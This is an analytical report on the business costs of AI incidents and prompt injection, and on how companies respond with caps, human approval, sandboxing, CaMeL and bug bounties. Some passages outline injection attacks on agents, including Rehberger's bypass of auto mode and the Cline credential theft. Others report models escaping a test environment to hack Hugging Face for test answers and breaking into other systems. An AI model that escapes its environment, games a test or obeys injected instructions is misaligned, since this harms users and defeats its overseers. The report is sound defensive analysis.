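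The amounts look far larger when a lab's own product causes the embarrassment. In February 2023 Reuters reported a mistake in a promotional video for Bard, Google's new chatbot. Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken it in 2004. According to *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023), shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell from $108 to about $99 that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

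A year later, users complained that Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images, sometimes replacing white people with people of other races. Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that Google paused the feature. Alphabet's shares fell 5.4% within days, losing $96.9 billion in market value, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*.

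Bard made its mistake in Google's own advertisement, and Gemini's images came from a fault in the product, so better resistance to manipulation would not have prevented either scandal.

The $100 billion was also a fall in Alphabet's market value, not money the company paid out. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so after the fall shareholders could sell for less. The company itself is worse off if it needs to raise money by issuing shares, if it pays employees in shares, or if investors were right to expect lower profits.

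Bard's wrong answer about a telescope was not investors' only concern. *Google stocks drop after AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in promo* (2023), a Reuters report published by Inquirer, also attributes the drop to a disappointing company event and fears that Google was falling behind Microsoft. Microsoft's shares rose about 3% the same day, according to TechCentral. Losing part of the search market to Microsoft could plausibly cost Google $100 billion, but it is hard to put that value on the wrong answer alone.

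That fear had not come true by August. The Irish Times (2023) reports that Alphabet's shares quickly lost 18% of their value, but that Microsoft's Bing had not taken search traffic from Google. Fortune (2023) reported that Alphabet gained $160 billion in market value in about a week in May after announcing new AI tools. These reports don't prove that Bard's mistake cost nothing, since the shares might have risen further without it, but they don't fit well with a lasting loss of $100 billion.

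### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a share-price change came from a particular piece of news. They look at how the share moved with the market before the news, use that relationship to predict its return around the event, and compare the prediction with what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, predict each company's returns using data from 250 trading days ending 50 days before the event, so that the event can't distort the prediction. They adjust for the overall market and for differences in returns between small and large companies and between companies with high and low accounting values relative to their share prices. They add up the abnormal returns over several days and average the totals across companies.

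The abnormal return can be estimated roughly for Gemini. DPTribune's *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reports that Alphabet fell 5.4% while the Nasdaq index fell 0.6%. If Alphabet normally moved in line with the Nasdaq, its abnormal return was −4.8%, or about $86 billion. This estimate removes the general movement of the market but not the effect of other news about Google or its rivals. For example, OpenAI had introduced its video generator Sora a week before the pause, and Fortune (2024) reports that Google's early lead in AI had seemingly disappeared.

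Gains in rivals' shares can also distort the comparison. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that bad news for one company can raise a competitor's share price, which lifts any index that includes the competitor. Comparing Alphabet with an index containing Microsoft would therefore exaggerate the effect of Bard's mistake.

Event studies become less useful over longer periods because ordinary price changes accumulate. A share that typically moves 2% a day will typically move about 15% over 60 trading days (2% × √60). An 8% fall stands out on the first day, but three months later nobody can tell from the price alone whether the effect remains. Even a clear abnormal return measures what investors thought, which may differ from what the company lost. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* cites evidence that share-price reactions to corporate acquisitions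 do not correlate with later measures of the value the deals created.

### What breaches and AI incidents do to share prices

| Study | Events | Average abnormal return | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 reports of cyberattacks on US companies, 2012–2022 | −0.30% over three days | Yes, but not over 11 days |
| Celeny and colleagues | All cyber incidents at 119 companies, 2012–2022 | −0.89% over three days | Not after correction |
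| Celeny and colleagues | Data breaches only | −1.3% over three days | Yes |
| *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* | AI incidents at five US financial companies | −21.04% over a short period | Too few companies to generalise |

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali needed a large sample because individual results ranged from a fall of 28% to a rise of 33%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. Dividing that by the square root of the sample size, 776, gives a standard error of about 0.14 points, so the average of −0.30% is just over two standard errors below zero. At a single company, a fall of that size would be indistinguishable from ordinary price changes.

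Publicity seems to make the losses larger. The average three-day fall was 0.41% when outlets with a wide reach reported the attack and 0.05% when outlets with little reach did. Bigger outlets may also choose to report worse attacks, so publicity may not explain the whole difference. Companies in the news for their first attack fell 0.79%, compared with 0.14% for those attacked before.

The calculation above treats the events as independent. In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier studies overstated their certainty because similar companies' shares tend to move together and incidents make prices more volatile. After correcting for both problems, they found a clear effect only for particular groups of incidents, including data breaches. In the later *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues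 again found no significant effect across all incidents.

The average data breach in the 2024 study reduced a company's market value by $1.9 billion, about 380 times the $4.99 million average cost in IBM's 2026 survey. Listed companies are often very large, which may explain part of the gap. Investors also try to estimate future losses that a survey may miss, and they may overreact. A furniture importer with no listed shares can't use either the $1.9 billion or the percentages to plan its budget.

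Lending, Minnick and Schorno, cited by Celeny and colleagues, found that companies' shares did 3.5% worse over the year after a breach. Banks also lost deposits, and other companies lost sales. Much of the harm from an agent that leaks customer records may therefore be reputational.

The 2024 study *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* reports a much larger effect, but one extreme case could account for it. A fall of 85% at one company and 5% at each of the other four would give almost the same average. The affected companies also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than others, though companies that were already troubled might have more incidents.

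Researchers now have enough recorded incidents for a larger study. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) identifies 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases. It dates them by when the harm began, where that is recorded, so an event study would also need the date investors first heard of them. Company filings may not help much, since Oxford Economics finds that their language on AI risk tends to be generic and reveals little about how often incidents happen or how serious they are.

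### Grok's scandals

Grok caused much more serious harm than Bard or Gemini, but the financial cost of that harm is harder to measure. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages on X, some praising Hitler, and xAI apologised. Within a week, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, so the scandal evidently didn't deter that customer.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users got Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, with simple requests. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. It also cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

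Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. Interaksyon's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* reports that the European Commission and the British regulator Ofcom opened investigations in January 2026, and that Ireland's data protection authority followed in February. Indonesia banned Grok, according to Newswav's *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. The Commission had not yet decided its case in early December, when Vergnolle published her article.

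The Commission can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The British limit is £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. For a company with a turnover of €3 billion, the maximum fines would be €180 million from the Commission and €300 million in Britain. A one-in-four chance of the full European fine alone would be an expected loss of €45 million. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but that was for its verification marks and advertising practices, not for Grok's images.

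The effect on revenue is unclear. The ban in Indonesia would have cut off users there, but the 83.5 million figure covers the quarter when the images were starting to spread, so it doesn't measure whether people left afterwards. xAI's shares were not publicly traded when the scandal broke, so an ordinary event study isn't possible.

Many of the people harmed by Grok's fake sexual images were not its customers, so they could not punish xAI by cancelling a subscription. Like the leak of an insurance broker's client records, the harm was an externality, and lawsuits are one way to make the company pay for it. Intelligibberish's *Grok's Deepfake Reckoning* (2026) reports that Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January 2026, saying that users had made sexualised images from her photographs, including one of her as a child.

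Parents of teenagers who died by suicide sued Character.AI in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025, alleging that the companies' chatbots contributed to the deaths. Neither claim depended on an agent with access to money or files. A chatbot developer can therefore face substantial legal costs from text alone, even if most companies that deploy chatbots face only embarrassment.

### Whether companies care about jailbreaks

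Blue41, the security company that found the flaw in bunq's assistant, claims that "companies do not care about jailbreaking" and says it cannot entirely disagree with them. It argues that people who want forbidden content can retrain a commercial model, download an open one with its safeguards already removed, or find much of the content through textbooks and search engines. But it expects jailbreaks to matter more as AI systems gain control over payments and communication. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI systems, so it benefits when companies worry about those systems.

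The claim is plausible for deployers. Remoteli.io's bot and the car dealer's chatbot went offline, which ended the embarrassment at little expense. A company can switch off a promotional chatbot far more easily than an agent that handles its refunds, so the threat of a prank gives it little reason to invest in defending the chatbot.

AI labs seem to care at least somewhat about misuse. Blue41 says that commercial providers use robust safeguards against it, which they would be unlikely to pay for otherwise. Google also suspended Gemini's image feature, even though this hurt a product it had just launched. But a reaction to one scandal doesn't prove lasting investment. Google told Bove that Bard's error showed the importance of testing, but it was already starting its testing programme that week, so the error may not have prompted the programme.

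Fear of bad publicity is also hard to separate from fear of lawsuits, regulation or actual misuse. The Grok case suggests that publicity alone can be a weak deterrent, because a company that gains attention from a scandal has less reason to prevent the next one. Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, though no court has established this.

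Regulators seem to have had more influence, but it was still limited. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that X restricted the editing of real people's pictures in January, and that Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December, extending the consequences of the scandal to companies that had no part in it.

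Reputational harm from public chatbots mainly gives labs a reason to control what their models produce, which does little to stop an agent from paying a fraudulent invoice.

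## What deployers and labs have done about the risk

If the threat of losses makes companies careful, it should affect how they use agents, what protection they buy and what they decide not to release. Companies publish little about these choices, so the evidence on deployers comes mostly from surveys, many of them conducted by firms that sell advice on AI.

### What companies say about security

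Security ranks high in most surveys about agents. In a Harvard Business Review survey reported by Fortune (2025), 31% of respondents called cybersecurity and privacy a main challenge, ahead of output quality (23%) and unprepared business processes (22%). McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two-thirds named security and risk as a barrier to using agents more widely, according to State of AI, a website that summarises consultants' research.

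The share of leaders who cite security as an issue depends heavily on how the question is worded. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 130 US leaders in late 2025, and 75% put security, compliance and auditability first among their requirements for deploying agents. Early in 2026 it ran its first global survey, of 2,110 senior leaders in 20 countries, according to CFOtech US's *KPMG survey finds leaders keep AI spending despite recession* (2026). KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) reports that nearly three in four were "somewhat or greatly concerned" about data security, privacy and risk. But in KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), only 42% named data privacy and cybersecurity as a barrier to scaling up. The 42% is probably the better guide to what leaders will do, since they can worry about a risk and go ahead anyway.

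In the United States, concern about these risks seems to have receded as companies began deploying agents. KPMG (2026) asked what stopped companies from showing a return on AI. The share naming risks such as privacy and cyberattacks fell from 74% to 58% in one quarter, while the share naming difficulty in scaling up rose from 33% to 65%. Over roughly the same period, the share of large US companies deploying agents rose from 42% to 54%, according to State of AI. Agents had not become safe in those few months, so the shift probably occurred because companies past the trial stage ran into practical problems they had not noticed before.

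A phrase such as "data security, privacy, and risk" also covers a regulator's fine or an employee's careless upload, so the surveys can't show how much of the worry is about outsiders manipulating agents.

Questions about specific precautions are more informative. In KPMG's late-2025 survey, 60% of companies barred agents from using sensitive data without human oversight. In a KPMG survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 43% of respondents had identified high-risk tasks that agents could not do on their own, and nearly 60% planned to have employees check every output. The largest change was in the share of US leaders who required people to validate what agents produce, which rose from 22% in early 2025 to 63% a year later, according to State of AI.

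### What a spending cap saves and costs

OpenAI's guide *Security & Privacy* tells developers to request only the access they need, ask for confirmation before destructive actions, and assume that prompt injection will reach their servers. Limits on an agent's authority are useful under that assumption because they still work after an attacker has fooled the model.

They also cost money, and the retailer with the refund agent can estimate how much. It faces 1,000 attacks a year, of which 5% succeed, and each success costs it $400. Suppose it caps the agent's refunds and sends larger requests to an employee, losing the $3 that the agent saves on each request it handles. Suppose thieves respond by asking for exactly the maximum, and that 1% of the retailer's 200,000 yearly requests exceed $200 and 10% exceed $50.

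| Cap per refund | Attack success rate | Yearly fraud | Savings given up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| $200 | 5% | $10,000 | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| $50 | 5% | $2,500 | $60,000 | $62,500 |

The model is equally easy to trick in all three cases. The $200 cap is worth having, but the $50 cap costs far more than the fraud it prevents because it sends 20,000 mostly honest requests to employees. A retailer that learned this would have good reason to raise the cap and accept more fraud.

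A thief can repeat a trick that works, so the retailer also needs a monthly limit on how much each customer can receive. This limit would rarely affect honest customers.

### What human approval costs and catches

Requiring approval for everything uses up much of the time that an agent saves. Suppose the furniture importer receives 500 invoices a month and its agent saves ten minutes on each, or about 83 hours. An employee who spends four minutes checking every payment would use up about 33 of those hours. Checking only new suppliers and changed bank details, perhaps 25 invoices a month at ten minutes each, would take about four hours. The selective check would also catch the doctored invoice, provided the importer's software detects that the account number has changed.

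Frequently asking people to approve an agent's actions may not stop dangerous ones. Willison describes a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that "auto mode", in which a second AI model judges each action, would have blocked 89% of these commands.

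Anthropic had an interest in people doing badly, because it used the result to support making auto mode the default on most of its plans. The testers were also clicking through a stream of routine requests, and an accounts clerk who sees one unfamiliar bank account a day might look much harder at it. But the finding is a problem for the many companies that plan to have employees check everything an agent produces, because that work is closer to the testers' than to the clerk's.

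Auto mode has its own weakness, because it is also an AI model. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack using a malicious download that got past it about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. One reader objected that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed a hostile instruction, and Willison agreed, but a company whose computer was taken over would suffer the same harm either way.

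Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sealed environment with restricted network access and keeping passwords and cloud credentials out of their reach. Like a spending cap, these measures limit the damage even if an attacker manipulates the agent.

### What the labs have built

Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson told Latent Space that his company's work for leading labs used to consist mostly of getting chatbots to break content rules. He said the focus is now "very much on agents and tool use". This is some of the most direct evidence that attention has moved from models' text to their actions. But the labs' products changed over the same period, and a lab that sells agents would have them tested even if attacks had never caused financial losses.

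Labs seldom publish what they spend on preventing prompt injection. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, Dane Stuckey wrote that the company was continuing to "invest heavily" in security (quoted by Willison). OpenAI lists automated monitoring, testing by internal and outside experts, and rewards for reporting new injection routes among its defenses.

Meta's bounty programme for Muse, its consumer agent, pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). The single-user maximum is about three-quarters of the whole prize fund in Gray Swan's first contest. A thief who took $10 from each victim would need 13,000 victims to earn as much, and would risk prison. The bounty should therefore attract many people who might otherwise sell or use an attack,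 although most reports will probably earn less than the maximum.

OpenAI has also become more open about planning for attacks that succeed. Its *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls these attacks "a frontier security challenge". A later OpenAI article on agent design compares injection to the tricks people play on customer-service staff. It says the aim should be to limit the effect of successful manipulation, which is more achievable than recognising every hostile message.

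Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026, applies this idea to data theft. It tightly restricts how ChatGPT can interact with outside systems, using fixed rules instead of an AI model's judgement. An injection can still mislead ChatGPT, but ChatGPT has few ways to send data to the attacker. OpenAI says most people don't need the mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection*. Willison likes the design but points out that it implies ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

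Google takes a similar approach with Gemini Spark, a personal agent it announced in May 2026. Each task runs on a fresh, isolated virtual machine, and the agent never handles the user's credentials directly.

### How CaMeL limits an agent

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates planning a task from reading untrusted text. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails or web pages and extracts the items the program needs, such as a date or an amount. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against security rules before carrying it out.

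Schulhoff's email assistant is a good test of CaMeL. The assistant has to forward operational messages, and one of them tells it to send mail to an attacker. Under CaMeL, by the time the second model reads that message, the first has already written a program that sends mail to one recipient. The first model never sees the hostile message, and the second can't send email. The attacker might still get an irrelevant message forwarded by making it look operational, but that would do little harm.

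Schulhoff originally wrote that this attack would defeat CaMeL. He described CaMeL as choosing an assistant's permissions in advance, so that one asked for a summary could only read mail. An assistant asked to forward messages could both read and send, and an injection could misuse both permissions. On February 10, 2026, he added a note saying that he had mischaracterised CaMeL and that this type of attack doesn't work against it. The correction weakens his broader case that companies can do little about injection, because the email assistant was his example of a dangerous agent.

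In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. A company that uses CaMeL also has to write the security rules. Schulhoff thinks the design is too complex for most engineering teams to extend with finer permissions, and his correction doesn't affect that point.

CaMeL also helps less when the agent has to act on information from a stranger. For a new supplier, the importer's agent has to take the account number from the invoice. CaMeL can detect that the number came from an untrusted document and stop the payment until a person approves it, but it can't check whether the number is right or, in the hotel's case, whether a guest's rival offer exists.

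### The market for AI security

Large security companies were buying AI security startups well before Schulhoff criticized the industry. Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI in April 2025, SentinelOne announced a deal for Prompt Security in August, and Check Point and F5 followed in September with deals for Lakera and CalypsoAI, respectively. These purchases show that the buyers expected demand, but they are weak evidence that the products work, because a company that sells a range of security software may want to offer an AI product regardless of its quality.

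In December 2025 Schulhoff predicted a "market correction" as companies realised that guardrails can't do what their makers promise. He gave no date or size for it. Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests the opposite. Capsule Security announced its $7 million in funding in April, and Gray Swan had closed its first large funding round by June. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board who has a commercial interest in the market as Gray Swan's co-founder, told Latent Space that demand for specialist AI security is "only going to grow". The two funding rounds don't rule out a correction, because investors fund young companies for sales they hope to see several years later.

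The data company Snowflake, which has its own AI agent, is an investor in Gray Swan. In March 2026 PromptArmor described how a prompt injection could make that agent run malicious code, a flaw that Snowflake has fixed. The flaw may have influenced Snowflake's decision to invest, but so may the prospect of offering Gray Swan's tools to its own customers.

Independent guardrail vendors could lose business even if buyers never become disillusioned. Auto mode is in effect a guardrail that Anthropic includes with its coding agent, and Muse comes with classifiers that look for injection attempts. A company that gets a filter from its lab may see no reason to buy another. Sales would fall because guardrails had become a standard feature, which is almost the opposite of what Schulhoff expects.

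### Agents that shop while injection remains unsolved

Meta launched Muse for adults on September 8, 2026, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) reports that it does these tasks on its user's behalf. Three weeks later, OpenAI unveiled its rival, Dots, less than a day after delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The agents ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra instead, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI went ahead with these shopping agents even though prompt injection remained unsolved.

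On December 2, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan and let the agents sign in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves each login, but the agent then stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI's help pages, as quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), say that its defences reduce the risk from malicious instructions "but they do not eliminate it".

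Cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz believes that leading technology companies rushed personal AI agents to market without enough security. He told CBS News (*Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, 2026) that he would love the help but doesn't trust Muse or Dots with his email or bank details.

The safeguards are still substantial. Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, writes that the company designed Muse assuming the agent may be under attack. The agent works in a sealed part of a computer reserved for one user and never sees the user's real credentials. A separate program called Sentinel, which the agent can't override, controls all its contact with the outside world. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), Sentinel asks the user to approve each purchase, money transfer or email. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate computer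 for each agent, rules that users can set, and an independent check before the agent acts. Dots ask before making a payment, and OpenAI requires users to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money.

Both companies therefore released their agents with the problem unsolved but required a person to approve the actions most likely to cause a direct loss. A hypothetical example suggests why waiting would have been hard to justify commercially. Suppose that launching three months early brings in a million subscribers at $20 a month, or $60 million in revenue, and that attackers take $500 from one subscriber in 1,000 during those months. Even if the company repaid the victims' entire $500,000 loss, the early launch would bring in 120 times as much. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for the agents' transactions, so it may not have to repay anything.

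On these numbers, competitive pressure easily outweighs exposure to theft. The calculation changes if a single injection can empty many accounts at once, or if one widely reported theft makes people afraid to connect their email. The second would be a reputational loss, though it would start with stolen money.

The approval requests may also protect the companies better than the users. If people approve purchases as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, there will be a record of the victim consenting to many of the thefts. A bank or a lab could use that record to argue that the payment was authorised.

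### Other reasons to spend on security

Labs may be responding to customer demand. OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode first to businesses, schools and healthcare organisations, and only in June 2026 to personal accounts, which makes sense if large customers were asking for it. KPMG also found that 72% of companies planned to get their agents from trusted technology providers. Customers may be asking for protection because they fear losses, in which case their risk affects the lab's sales.

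Regulation is hard to separate from customer demand. A hospital that leaks records has to answer to regulators as well as patients, and the 75% figure in KPMG's survey combines security with compliance and auditability. A company that logs its agents' actions in detail to satisfy an auditor can also investigate a theft more easily.

Companies may also be buying sealed environments because they fear the models themselves. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get the answers to a test. Nine days later Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems in three incidents, and in August Meta reported a similar case. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) cites these events in urging companies to consider what an agent can reach and how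 quickly they can stop it. No thief was involved, but the precautions are largely the same as those against theft. A sealed environment contains a model whether it misbehaves on its own or an outsider has fooled it, so a company may buy one without ever having thought about prompt injection.

Some of this activity must also be marketing. Meta announced its bounties on the day it launched Muse, in a post meant to persuade people to trust Muse with their inboxes. An Anthropic engineer joked that the company should have titled its auto mode article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Real security work can also serve as publicity, and a company pays a $130,000 bounty only if someone breaks in. But companies have more reason to announce security spending than to disclose what prompted it.

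### Whether anything changed because of a loss

By early 2026, 63% of large US companies already had people validate their agents' work, and Lockdown Mode came out in February. The Grok and Bankr theft, the largest clear case on the public record, happened in May, so the dates don't show that thefts led to spending. Earlier thefts that companies kept private may have influenced it, but outsiders can't check.

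Bankr's block on Grok is the best example of a restriction imposed after a loss, but it is not encouraging, because the company let the block lapse until the second theft.

Cline, which makes a coding agent, also acted late. Early in 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use text in a public bug report to manipulate the agent that sorted such reports, and eventually obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. According to Willison, Cline did not act on the warning promptly, and somebody used the flaw to release an altered version of its product. Cline withdrew that version. The attacker had only added another AI agent to it, so Cline probably lost more staff time and trust than money.

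Sheasha presents the elaborate protections in Meta's Muse mainly as a response to trials by Meta's staff and to flaws that outside researchers reported. He writes that staff had been using Muse since early 2026, and that handing it their inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". The timing could also suggest a link to an earlier attack. Around the end of May 2026, three months before Muse appeared, people took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to attach a new email address.

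Researchers' reports seem to prompt more changes than thefts do. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a website could get Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the sequence of links Claude followed. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem, stopped Claude from following links on pages it had fetched. Other companies have had more trouble fixing such flaws. According to Schulhoff, researchers more than once reported an injection flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser that remained after the company said it had fixed it. Microsoft had 144 days to deal with an injection that copies itself from one Word document to the next, but by late July it had no fix for the whole class of attack.

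Companies don't always spend more on security after a breach. In IBM's 2025 survey, 49% of organisations that had suffered one planned to invest more in security, down from 63% a year earlier.

Rehberger worries that when a company lets an agent act without supervision and nothing goes wrong, it will gradually take the lack of an attack as proof that the agent is secure. He calls this "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain how NASA came to tolerate the faults behind the Challenger disaster. The rise in human validation shows that many companies have so far increased supervision. But checking takes time, and a company that has approved thousands of harmless payments will be tempted to stop looking at them.
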